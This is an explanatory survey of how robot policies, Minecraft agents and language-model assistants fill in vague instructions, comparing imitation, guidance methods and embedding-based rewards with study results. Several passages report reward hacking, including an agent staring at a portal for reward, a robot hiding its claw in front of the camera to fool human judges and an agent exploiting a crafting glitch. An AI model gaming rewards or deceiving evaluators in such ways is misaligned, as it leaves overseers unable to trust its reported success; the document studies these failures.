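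The team's later method, which Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *APT*, keeps the separate first stage but then trains the whole network together. They tested the idea on simulated pick-and-place tasks by training the same design with and without the first stage:

| Test | Without separate action training | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 88% | 98% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 56% | 84% |
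| Unfamiliar containers | 66% | 92% |
| Unfamiliar objects and surroundings | 34% | 58% |

The gains are larger when the instruction names something new. But these tests vary objects and layouts at random, so they measure how well a robot follows new instructions in general more than how well it resists a particular habit.

### Guidance at run time

*Counterfactual action guidance*, which Fang and colleagues propose, adapts the guidance used in STEVE-1 to robots, using the movements predicted with and without the instruction:

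guided movement = movement without + ω · (movement with − movement without)

Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary policy, so ω corresponds to 1 + λ in STEVE-1. But this formula adjusts the movements instead of the probabilities of actions. Suppose the robot would move 10 cm left without an instruction and 4 cm left with one, and the requested object is 5 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5 it moves 1 cm left, and with ω = 3 it moves 8 cm right and overshoots. Fang and colleagues found that too much guidance made the robots less accurate, and chose 1.5 for π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

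The movement without an instruction can come from the same policy with the text removed, or from a separate model trained only on images. The separate model gave better results on LIBERO-CF:

| Version of π0.5 | Touched named object | Touched habitual object | Completed requested task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% |
| Guidance, same policy | 40.5% | 59.8% | 16.8% |
| Guidance, separate model | 46.3% | 52.2% | 21.7% |

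Even with the separate model, π0.5 touched the habitual object more often than the named one. The instruction affected OpenVLA-OFT much less to begin with, and that policy touched the named object in 11.3 per cent of trials at best. Guidance exaggerates the difference an instruction makes to a policy's movement, so it has little effect when the policy moves in nearly the same way with and without the instruction.

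STEVE-1 was trained for guidance by randomly removing instructions, but this method also failed here. When Fang and colleagues used it to fine-tune π0.5, the model touched the named object in 9.5 per cent of trials on the Spatial tasks, down from 39.3 per cent. A likely reason is that LIBERO's scenes usually reveal the task, so training without instructions strengthened the model's habit of relying on the scene, which already worked. In STEVE-1's recordings, by contrast, similar landscapes lead to many different goals.

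Guidance can also strengthen the wrong effect of an instruction. When Zhang and colleagues moved a can of soup, π0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 trials without guidance but only 5 with guidance. The word "soup" was directing the arm towards the can's old location, and guidance amplified that effect. They therefore used pathway-separated guidance, which adjusts the two routes through the network separately. It multiplies the effect of locating the named object in the image and subtracts the instruction's direct effect on the movement.

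### How the remedies compare

Zhang and colleagues tested several remedies on LIBERO-PRO, which either moves the requested object or asks for a different one in the same scene. The table gives success rates, with ordinary LIBERO tasks for comparison. It includes RSS, another method that strengthens the instruction relative to a prediction made without it, but which requires training:

| Policy | Ordinary tasks | Object moved | Different object requested |
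|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 31.7% | 29.6% |
| π0.5 with counterfactual action guidance | 87.7% | 29.6% | 32.1% |
| π0.5 with pathway-separated guidance | 95.2% | 44.7% | 34.3% |
| APT | 96.1% | 18.8% | 30.9% |
| RSS | 96.6% | 46.1% | 37.1% |

All of them still succeed less often when asked for a different object, at a rate at least 55 points below that on ordinary tasks. The second row uses the version of guidance that reuses the same policy, which was also the weaker version on LIBERO-CF. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings for their own method using some of the starting positions they later tested it on, so its results may be slightly inflated.

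Zhang and colleagues' comparison of APT with π0.5 conflicts with that of APT's developers, Xu and colleagues. On the same three groups of tasks, Xu and colleagues report that when the instruction named a different object, π0.5 succeeded about 1 per cent of the time and the best version of APT 33 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found 30 and 31 per cent. The disagreement is mainly about π0.5, the policy APT is supposed to improve on, and differences in the released models or the test set-up might explain it. Until the cause is known, the comparison with and without separate action training is better evidence for the method.

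Zhang and colleagues' comparison doesn't include LangForce, but Xu and colleagues tested it across all four parts of LIBERO-PRO. It succeeded in 21 per cent of tasks with a different requested object and 7 per cent of those with a moved object. They suggest that it adapts poorly to a new layout because it relies too heavily on language. That would fit the soup example, where a stronger response to the words also strengthened the influence of the remembered location.

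### Changing the recordings

Lian and colleagues regard methods like theirs as a way to make better use of existing data. In the long term, they recommend collecting more recordings in which the same scene could lead to several tasks. A small experiment by Fang and colleagues suggests that even a few help. They gave π0.5 20 demonstrations of the habitual task in each scene and up to two of each alternative, and then tested four alternative tasks ten times each. The entropy column is my calculation from the mix of demonstrations in a scene:

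| Demonstrations per alternative | H(ℓ \| v) at the start | Success without guidance | Success with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 0.53 bits | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 0.82 bits | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Extra demonstrations also teach the movements, so the improvement isn't all due to better use of the instruction. But guidance adds no new skills, and it helped in every row, so the robot's habits must have been keeping it from doing things it could already do.

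Training a robot on several tasks per scene still wouldn't teach it to follow details about how to do each task. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested instructions such as "grasp the carrot by the green end", where the user adds a detail, as they naturally would, to stop the robot from filling it in. They reran failed attempts from the same starting point with a sentence explaining what to correct. Three general-purpose policies succeeded in 12.8 per cent of these reruns. With the opposite correction, they succeeded in 11.8 per cent, so the content of the correction made almost no difference.

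The likely cause is that robot datasets usually give one short instruction for a whole recording. "Put the carrot on the plate" identifies the task but doesn't change as the arm approaches, grasps and lifts. Park and colleagues added about six sentences to each of 43,771 recordings to describe how the robot moved in each segment, then fine-tuned five models on the annotated recordings. In about 84 per cent of cases, the robots then moved in the direction a correction specified. Models given the same amount of extra training on the original instructions did so in about 53 per cent of cases, where chance is 50 per cent.

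The improvement didn't extend to every kind of detail. When Park and colleagues told the retrained robots which end of a carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to place a spoon on, the robots complied no more often than chance. Most of the added sentences described directions of movement, and very few mentioned parts of objects.

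## What fills the gap when the embedding is used as a reward?

When a goal embedding serves as a reward, an agent trained from scratch fills the gap with whichever high-scoring behaviour it finds. That behaviour can be sensible, such as hunting a cow with a sword, or useless, such as staring at a portal without going near it. If training instead starts from a pretrained policy and penalises the agent for departing from it, human habits again fill part of the gap.

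### Scoring every moment

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning, gives the usual formula:

r(s) = w(s) · u(g)

Here w(s) is the embedding of what the agent currently sees and u(g) is the goal embedding, both of length 1. The agent is trained to maximize total reward, but most methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1.

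This changes how the agent fills in a vague goal. Suppose the goal is "chop a tree" and the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends chopping. It can start chopping by hand after 50 steps, or make an axe first and start after 300. With γ = 0.99, rewards that start at step T and continue indefinitely have a discounted total of 100 × 0.99^T, which is 60.5 for chopping by hand and 4.9 for making the axe first. An agent that maximises this reward would therefore never make an axe, even if most players did, whereas an imitator would make one as often as players did.

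The encoder can reverse this preference because its scores also depend on what people usually do. If MineCLIP gave much higher scores to frames with an axe in them, the agent would always make the axe. Human habits can therefore still affect the result, but through how the encoder scores outcomes rather than how the agent chooses actions.

### MineCLIP as a reward

Fan and colleagues trained agents on 12 Minecraft tasks with MineCLIP as the reward. The policy reused MineCLIP's image features but had never imitated a player. For each task, MineCLIP compared the agent's recent play with the goal and with several other descriptions, such as "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep", and gave the probability P that the goal was the best match. With N descriptions, the reward was

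r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

Subtracting 1/N removes the reward for a match no better than a random guess. Without the subtraction, the success rate for hunting a cow fell from 83.5 per cent to zero.

On the eight tasks with animals or monsters, the agents also received a bonus when the game confirmed that they had succeeded. The table compares this combination with a reward that Fan and colleagues wrote by hand and with the bonus alone, on six of those tasks:

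| Task | MineCLIP and bonus | Hand-written reward | Bonus alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |

MineCLIP helped agents find behaviour that they rarely found with the bonus alone. But the game's own check defined success, so the embedding didn't need to specify it. The set-up also filled in details that the instruction left open. The hunting agents, for example, started with a diamond sword and had no way to craft anything else.

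The other four tasks had no bonus, so they are a better test of the embedding. One instruction was "find a nether portal", by which Fan and colleagues meant that the agent should walk up to the portal and go through it. With the reward above, an agent could learn to stare at its target without moving closer. Staring does arguably satisfy the word "find", and it earns a reward at every step. Fan and colleagues fixed this by rewarding only the change in the score:

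r_t = P_t − P_{t−1}

If we ignore discounting, these rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one, so the agent gains nothing by staring. The change worked better for static targets, but on the hunting task it reduced success from 83.5 per cent to zero. The best way to turn an embedding into a reward therefore depends on the task, and someone has to notice the unwanted behaviour before they can correct it.

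Fan and colleagues also used MineCLIP to judge whether agents had completed these four tasks. They averaged its scores over each attempt and counted the attempt as a success if the average was above a threshold. An agent that stared at a portal for long enough could therefore have passed. MineCLIP's near-perfect agreement with human judgments doesn't rule this out, because Fan and colleagues measured it on a fixed set of attempts rather than on attempts by agents that were learning to raise the score.

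The agreement was also weaker for vaguer requests. MineCLIP's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 100, was 91.4 for "build a fence" but only 63.7 for "build a house". If the test had equal numbers of positive and negative clips, labelling every clip "build a house" would have scored 66.7.

### CLIP as a reward for a simulated robot

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used ordinary CLIP models to train a simulated humanoid. The only reward was the similarity between an image of the robot and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of the researchers watched 100 attempts at each task and counted an attempt as successful if the robot held the pose for at least half the time:

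| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |

Standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot because its feet are round. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the other two failures occurred because CLIP can't distinguish such slightly different poses from ordinary standing. If so, a robot with its arms crossed would get about the same reward as one with its arms at its sides, and the agent would have little incentive to cross its arms even though the user specified that pose.

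Details unrelated to the pose also affected the results. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot learned to kneel in 36 per cent of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91 per cent, and a better camera angle to 100 per cent. Only the largest of four CLIP models worked at all on this task.

Rocamonde and colleagues also tried to remove irrelevant information from the reward by adding a baseline sentence, "a humanoid robot". If s, g and b are the embeddings of the image, the goal and the baseline, the ordinary reward splits into two parts:

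s · g = s · b + s · (g − b)

The first part measures how much the image looks like a humanoid robot in general, and the second how much it looks like one that is kneeling. Their method can reduce or remove the influence of the first part, so the agent gains less by looking more like a typical robot. This brought CLIP's scores closer to human judgements of kneeling, but it doesn't add information about how the user wanted the robot to kneel. Rocamonde and colleagues warn that the reward will still be wrong if the text contains too little information about what the user intends, and suggest that future systems could discuss the task with the user.

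### When the scores are wrong

Many failures occur because behaviour that breaks the instruction earns a high reward. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents in three games with step-by-step written instructions, using similarity scores as extra rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to fetch a key and leave the room, but it received rewards even for falling off cliffs.

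They also tested the scores directly by altering one side of matching pairs of instructions and recorded play. They reversed the recording, negated the instruction, swapped the order of two steps or removed one. The altered pairs still scored highly, so an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine could earn a reward for only picking up the tool. Some of the loss of goal information in contrastive encoders therefore causes errors in the reward, which the agent learns to exploit.

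Huang and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on similarity rewards, and these scored 41 and 49 per cent below an agent rewarded for exploring new situations. An agent with neither kind of extra reward scored 28 per cent below the exploration agent, so adding the similarity rewards made performance worse. In a separate experiment, they started with a correct reward and found that adding small rewards in the wrong places did more damage than removing some of the rewards for real progress.

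To reduce errors in the reward, Huang and colleagues gave each reward only once, required a high score for it, and reduced it if that score occurred often. This raised one agent's score from 12.4 to 37.5 in Minigrid, a navigation game, but the same agent's score fell from 9.4 to 8.0 in Crafter. They left ambiguous instructions for future work, so these results mostly concern errors in the reward rather than gaps in the request.

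Similarity rewards remain in use partly because they are fast to compute. *Reward-Zero* (2026) reports that CLIP scores an image in about 5 milliseconds, while a larger model takes about 2 seconds to write a caption. It also reports that the scores were noisier when the relevant objects were small or partly hidden. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes similarity rewards as too coarse for much robotic manipulation, and instead uses a vision-language model to choose between behaviours.

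More capable models don't necessarily solve the problem. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini estimated a robot's progress from video, and agents trained on their estimates mostly failed by *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without doing the task. The two models often mistakenly gave partial credit when the robot was near an object or lined up with it but hadn't finished. Failures with the paper's own model more often came from rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from.

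Paraphrasing an instruction can also change the reward for the same robot behaviour, an effect that *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses this effect by adjusting the instruction before training until a vision-language model correctly judges a few demonstrations. The demonstrations can supply details that the user's words left out.

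### Does an optimiser do things that no person would?

In theory, a model trained to imitate people fills in a vague goal with what people usually do, while a model trained from scratch to maximise reward fills it in with whatever scores highest. The reported failures support only part of this contrast.

Staring at the portal fits it well, because the behaviour arguably satisfies the instruction and scores highly, but few players would do it. Falling off a cliff, however, doesn't satisfy a request to fetch a key, so the optimiser isn't filling in something the user left open. This is most like overriding in an imitator, because the agent acts against the instruction, but the cause is an error in the reward rather than a habit.

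Optimisers also often do what a person would. Rocamonde and colleagues' robot knelt when told to kneel, and Fan and colleagues' agents hunted cows. A good reward leaves few odd ways to score highly on tasks like these, and the encoder learned what such tasks look like from human pictures and videos. But a success rate doesn't measure how an agent filled in the remaining details, such as whether the robot knelt on one knee or two.

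An optimiser also doesn't always find the behaviour that scores highest. Baker and colleagues trained agents to make a diamond pickaxe in ten minutes, with a reward for each useful item along the way. This reward came from the game's item counts rather than an embedding, but it also left open how to get each item. Players usually get sticks by chopping trees, turning the logs into planks and the planks into sticks. The agent that started from random weights occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves, a method it could find by accident, and never learned to collect logs reliably. Logs would have earned more reward, but collecting one takes about 60 attack actions in a row, which a policy that attacks half the time at random has about a one in 10^18 chance of doing.

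An optimiser can also exploit human judgements of its results. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people watched a robot through a single camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the judges could not tell the difference from that view.

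### Starting from a pretrained policy

Baker and colleagues also ran this training from pretrained policies. The one that worked best was the early-game model, which is VPT after further cloning on videos of the first few minutes of play. To keep the agent from losing its skills, they added a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy:

penalty = ρ · KL(β, π) = ρ Σ β(a) log( β(a) / π(a) )

Here β is the frozen pretrained policy, which provides the behaviour prior, π is the policy in training, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Reinforcement learning often uses a bonus for randomness instead, which makes an agent try actions equally often when it has no reason to prefer one. Baker and colleagues considered that hopeless in Minecraft and wanted the agent to copy the pretrained policy wherever actions seemed equally valuable.

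A single decision shows why the penalty has this effect. Let Q(a) be the value of action a, meaning the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. The best policy maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − ρ Σ β(a) log( β(a) / π(a) )

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, a small increase in any π(a) must bring the same benefit, μ:

Q(a) + ρ β(a) / π(a) = μ

Rearranging gives

π(a) = ρ β(a) / (μ − Q(a))

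If two actions have the same value, they have the same denominator, so the odds between them are the same under π as under β. A cloned policy also chooses this way between actions that fit its goal equally well. If all actions have the same value, π equals β.

Baker and colleagues weakened the penalty during training. They set ρ to 0.2 at the start and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each of about 4,000 iterations, so it ended near 0.2 × 0.9995^4000 = 0.027. They found that a strong penalty prevented the agent from pursuing the reward properly, while a weak one failed to protect its skills. The schedule was meant to protect those skills early and let the agent depart from human habits later.

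The tree example shows the effect. As before, β is 0.50 for chopping by hand, 0.10 for crafting an axe first and 0.40 for wandering. Suppose wandering has a value of 0 and chopping by hand a value of 1. The axe has a value of either 1 or 1.1:

| Option | Axe = 1, ρ = 0.2 | Axe = 1, ρ = 0.027 | Axe = 1.1, ρ = 0.2 | Axe = 1.1, ρ = 0.027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chop by hand | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
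| Craft an axe first | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Wander | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

When the two ways of chopping have equal value, the agent prefers its hands by 5 to 1 at both penalty strengths, just as the pretrained policy does. When the axe is slightly better, the strong penalty keeps the agent mostly chopping by hand, but the weak one lets it switch to the axe. Real training only estimates these values, so late in training a small error in the estimates could have the same effect as a real advantage.

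### What the penalty preserved

The penalty made a large difference to how far the agents got:

| Starting point | Penalty | Progress towards a diamond pickaxe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | Occasional sticks, no reliable log collection |
| VPT | Yes | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables only |
| Early-game model | Yes | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

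Without the penalty, the agent learned to obtain only the four items that the early-game model could already make. Baker and colleagues think it lost later skills, such as crafting a pickaxe, while improving at the first ones. The later skills had not yet earned any reward, so nothing else in training preserved them. The comparison is limited because each condition had one run, and the run without the penalty used a lower learning rate. At the standard rate, that agent didn't even learn to collect logs.

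In this experiment, the options appeared equal in value mostly because the agent hadn't yet learned which were better. Crafting a pickaxe was far more valuable than wandering, but an agent that had never been rewarded for a pickaxe couldn't have learned that. The penalty helped because human habits were a good guide to where the next reward was. The experiment didn't test whether the agent also followed human habits when several methods really were equally good.

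Some of the agent's behaviour resembled skilled human play. It explored caves, mined in efficient patterns and went back to crafting tables it had placed. But it rarely placed its torches, which Baker and colleagues had included in the reward because light helps players see and keeps monsters from appearing. The agent got the reward for having torches whether or not it used them.

### A crafting shortcut

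Human habits didn't prevent every bad solution. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent, trained from the basic VPT model, that learned to exploit a glitch in Minecraft. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears in the inventory even though the player hasn't crafted it. The player can't use the item, but the reward function counted it, so the agent collected the reward for a crafting table without getting one it could use to make better tools.

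The penalty applied during this training, but it may do little to prevent such a shortcut. Players do click recipes and close the inventory, so only the timing is unusual. In the single-decision model above, with two possible actions, raising one action's probability from 5 to 90 per cent incurs a penalty of about 0.4 at the initial penalty strength and 0.05 at the final one. A crafting table earned a reward of 1. The real training objective is more complicated, but the penalty for a few slightly unusual actions can be smaller than the reward they bring.

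The agent trained from the early-game model didn't learn the shortcut. The researchers attribute this to its recordings, which contained many more examples of players crafting basic items properly and so gave it a stronger habit of doing the same. Once an agent can regularly make better tools, it also misses the larger rewards that come later if it takes the shortcut. A prior based on human play therefore helped most when it came from people doing this task.

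The consequences of the glitch are less certain. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers thought it was the main reason that training from basic VPT failed to reach even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. But Baker and colleagues reported that this agent learned to mine iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe. They thought it later failed to smelt the ore because VPT was too unlikely to try smelting. So the shortcut can't have blocked all real crafting in the run they reported, though it may have slowed the agent down or affected only some of its attempts.

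## How do language-model assistants complete a vague request?

A language-model assistant completes a vague request with whatever usually follows similar words in a similar context. If a user asks it to plan a week in China in July, the assistant has to choose the cities, assume a budget and decide whether to mention visas. It learned what is usual from text that people wrote, then from further training in which its developer rewarded some kinds of answer more than others.

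### What carries over from the Minecraft agents

An assistant receives the request as text, as the robot policies do, rather than as a separate goal embedding. For every word it writes, the network can draw on the request, earlier messages, any files and the application developer's instructions. Unlike STEVE-1, which can only act, an assistant can also reason in writing about what the user probably meant, and it can state an assumption or ask a question.

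A vague request only partly determines the output. An assistant gives a probability to every possible answer, and many answers would satisfy the same wording. Pretraining is behaviour cloning applied to text, with the next word in place of the next action, so two answers that fit a request equally well start with odds that reflect how common each one is in the training text. Guidance couldn't break the same kind of tie in STEVE-1.

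### How post-training changes the defaults

After pretraining, developers train the model further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. This stage, called *post-training*, deliberately installs some defaults, such as answering a question instead of continuing the user's text. A common version maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − ρ Σ π(y) log( π(y) / β(y) )

Here y is a possible answer and r(y) is its rating. As in VPT's reward training, β is the pretrained model, π is the model in training and ρ sets the strength of the penalty, although VPT's penalty compared the two distributions in the opposite order. The best policy is

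π(y) ∝ β(y) · exp( r(y) / ρ )

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pretrained model opens 10 per cent of its explanations with a summary, that raters give those explanations one extra point, and that ρ is 0.2. The odds of a summary start at 1 to 9, and post-training multiplies them by e⁵, or about 148, so the model then opens with a summary 94 per cent of the time. If the raters don't care whether the summary is a sentence or a list, post-training doesn't change the odds between the two.

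The raters don't know the eventual user, so the defaults they install are the ones they think suit people in general.

### Leaving requirements out of a prompt

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often assistants do what a prompt leaves unsaid. They used three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. The experiment had four steps:

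1. They collected possible requirements from developers' existing prompts, from a language model's suggestions and from errors that smaller models had made. Three people marked the important ones, which left 20 for each task. One travel requirement was to mention visa rules, and one for product descriptions was to avoid special characters.
2. They wrote prompts that each stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements. They rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts.
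3. They ran the prompts with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and o3-mini.
4. A program or another language model checked the outputs against all 20 requirements, including the unstated ones. When a person reviewed 1,095 of the language model's verdicts, the two agreed 95.6 per cent of the time.

On average, the models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out. But in 41.1 per cent of cases they met an unstated requirement almost always, meaning in at least 98 per cent of outputs. The share varied widely with the kind of requirement:

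| Kind of requirement | Number | Met almost always when unstated |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 41.1% |
| Format | 5 | 70.7% |
| Content | 45 | 39.9% |
| Style | 10 | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 36 | 53.2% |
| Applies only in some cases | 24 | 22.9% |
| From developers' existing prompts | 21 | 65.2% |
| From a language model's suggestions | 14 | 40.0% |
| From errors by smaller models | 25 | 21.5% |

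The overall figure of 41 per cent depends heavily on how the team built the list. Of the 60 requirements, 25 came from mistakes that models had already made, so it's unsurprising that other models often missed them too. A list drawn only from developers' prompts would have given 65 per cent. The format figure is based on only five requirements.

The low figure for conditional requirements is more informative. A weather warning matters only for some trips, so a typical travel answer doesn't include one, and the model has to recognise when one is needed. The checks counted a conditional requirement as met whenever it didn't apply, so the models probably did even worse in the cases where it did apply.

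Yang and colleagues suggest that models do well on format because post-training builds in such widely shared habits. They didn't compare models before and after post-training, so this is a guess, but their results on model updates support it. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely than the May version to produce easily skimmed text when the prompt didn't ask for it. People's writing can't have changed that much in three months, so the likelier cause is a change in how OpenAI trained the model.

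Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, most behaviour stayed the same or improved. But success fell by more than 20 per cent on 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Success on unstated requirements also varied more when only the rest of the prompt changed. Excluding requirements that conflicted with each other, the standard deviation between prompts was 7 to 8 points for an unstated requirement, compared with 0.8 points for a stated one.

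### Why stating everything doesn't solve it

A user can write down every requirement, but models meet requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. Models met a single requirement 98.7 per cent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama-3.3.

Some requirements conflict. Asking for an explanation that a beginner could follow made models less likely to describe error handling or the libraries the code needs. Among conflicting pairs like these, success fell by up to 41 points. Models also failed to meet requirements that had no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81 points when the prompt also contained 18 other requirements. In these cases the prompt does specify the behaviour, so the model isn't filling in a gap when it fails. It may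 be overriding the instruction or losing track of a long list.

Yang and colleagues deliberately left requirements out of prompts, using a search algorithm to choose which of the 19 to state and scoring each candidate prompt on all 20. The selected prompts were more than 40 per cent shorter and raised average success by 3.8 points, although most of the gain came from product descriptions. Presumably because the model met many format requirements anyway, the algorithm dropped 77 per cent of them, compared with 53 per cent of requirements overall. Such a prompt relies on one model's defaults, so an update to that model could undo the gain.

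### Do newer models guess better?

The main experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025. Later experiments on health advice and lesson planning showed the same pattern, including with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. On these two tasks, models met stated requirements 83.6 per cent of the time and unstated ones 59.5 per cent. They met an unstated requirement almost every time in only 25.1 per cent of cases, so the 41.1 per cent from the main experiments doesn't apply to every task.

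Two studies from October 2026 remove information from requests to more recent systems. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, gave 48 computer tasks to agents built on five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4. They ran each model in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. For each run they checked whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept to the rules in the full version of the request:

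| What the request left out | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the instructions left out the rules, the agents finished the tasks as often as before but almost never followed the rules. The tasks exaggerate this effect by design, because they offer tools that reach protected information or otherwise break the unstated rules. An agent that uses such a tool isn't disobeying anyone. A careful employee might leave a file of passwords alone without being told, but couldn't guess all of an organisation's rules. Still, someone who checked only whether the tasks were finished wouldn't have noticed that the rules were missing.

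In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The researchers made questions vaguer by removing limits such as a time period or population, or by replacing technical terms with broader ones, such as "pain relievers" for "non-aspirin NSAIDs". The agents' reports covered less of what the original questions called for, but their citations supported the claims about as well as before.

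The agents' searches also contained more words that did not appear in the question, earlier searches or the documents they had found. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents supplied the missing details from what they had learned in training. The increase is partly due to the question itself, since one with fewer details has fewer words to reuse. But the agents could have taken more words from the documents instead, and they did not.

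The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models guess better. In the 2025 experiments, o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, met 44.7 per cent of unstated requirements almost every time, compared with about 37 per cent for Llama-3.3. But skill at carrying out clear instructions doesn't guarantee skill at guessing missing ones. In AM-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two best models with full instructions and the two worst when averaged over all the vague versions. They succeeded in 17.0 and 13.6 per cent of the vague runs, while DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 24.8 per cent. Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, which could have lowered the scores of models that asked them. However, when Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped, the order of the models stayed the same.

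### The same guess every time

When a coding request has several readings, a model that answers it repeatedly often writes programs that behave the same way. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on short Python exercises whose descriptions other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They had each model write ten programs for every exercise. In 50 to 73 per cent of the exercises, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically on the tests.

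Programs can agree even when the model has chosen the wrong reading of a request. With GPT-4.1-mini, all ten programs for an exercise agreed but were wrong in 11 per cent of the original exercises, 23 per cent of the ambiguous ones and 32 per cent of the incomplete ones. A user who repeats a vague request and gets the same result therefore can't conclude that the request was clear.

"Wrong" here means different from what the exercise's author wanted. The task in one of the original exercises is to return the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the tests expected the largest whole number. Many people would have read the description as Claude did, so some of these failures are due more to the author's unusual intention than to a poor guess by Claude.

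Lower temperatures made the problem worse, as they do for STEVE-1's ties. GPT-4.1-mini repeated a single wrong reading on 15.1 per cent of the original exercises at a temperature of 0.2, and on 10.3 per cent at 1.0.

### What coding agents install when nobody names a tool

Most software relies on libraries and services that other people wrote. A user who tells a coding agent to "add user authentication" (a login system) leaves that choice open, and the agent often installs something straight away. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, sent 2,430 such prompts to Anthropic's coding agent in four newly created projects. None of the prompts named a tool. They used three models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6), five wordings for each kind of task and three runs of each. In 2,073 responses they could identify a main choice:

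| Task | Most common choice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests and releases automatically | GitHub Actions | 94% |
| Taking payments | Stripe | 91% |
| Interface components | shadcn/ui | 90% |
| Switching features on and off | Code written from scratch | 69% |
| Database | PostgreSQL | 58% |
| Login system | Code written from scratch | 48% |
| Live updates | Code written from scratch | 21% |

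The project's existing code strongly influenced how the agent filled in what the request left open. In the Python project, the agent always wrote its own login system, while in one of the JavaScript projects it chose a library called NextAuth.js 91 per cent of the time.

The choice also depended on the model. Sonnet 4.5 chose a library called Prisma to connect that JavaScript project to its database in 79 per cent of responses, and Opus 4.5 did so in 40 per cent. Opus 4.6 never chose Prisma and always used a newer library, Drizzle. Each figure comes from at most 15 responses, but a drop from 40 per cent to zero between two versions of Opus is still large. A user who repeated a request after switching versions could have received a project built on a different database library.

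These results have weaknesses. Many prompts asked "what should I use", which invites a recommendation that the user can see and reject, so those prompts don't test whether the model silently fills in what a request leaves open. Claude itself extracted the choices from the responses. The researchers also can't separate the effect of a tool's quality from the effect of how often it appears in training data. They have a commercial interest in the subject, since their company, Amplifying (2026), sells services that help makers of developer tools improve how coding agents find and use their products.

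Academic work on older models found a similar concentration. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks without naming a library. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. The models used NumPy, a numerical library, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't need it.

The researchers also described five projects for which Python is a poor choice because speed matters, such as a low-latency trading platform. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model ever used Rust, a fast language suited to such work. When the researchers asked the models to rank languages for the same projects, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 cases.

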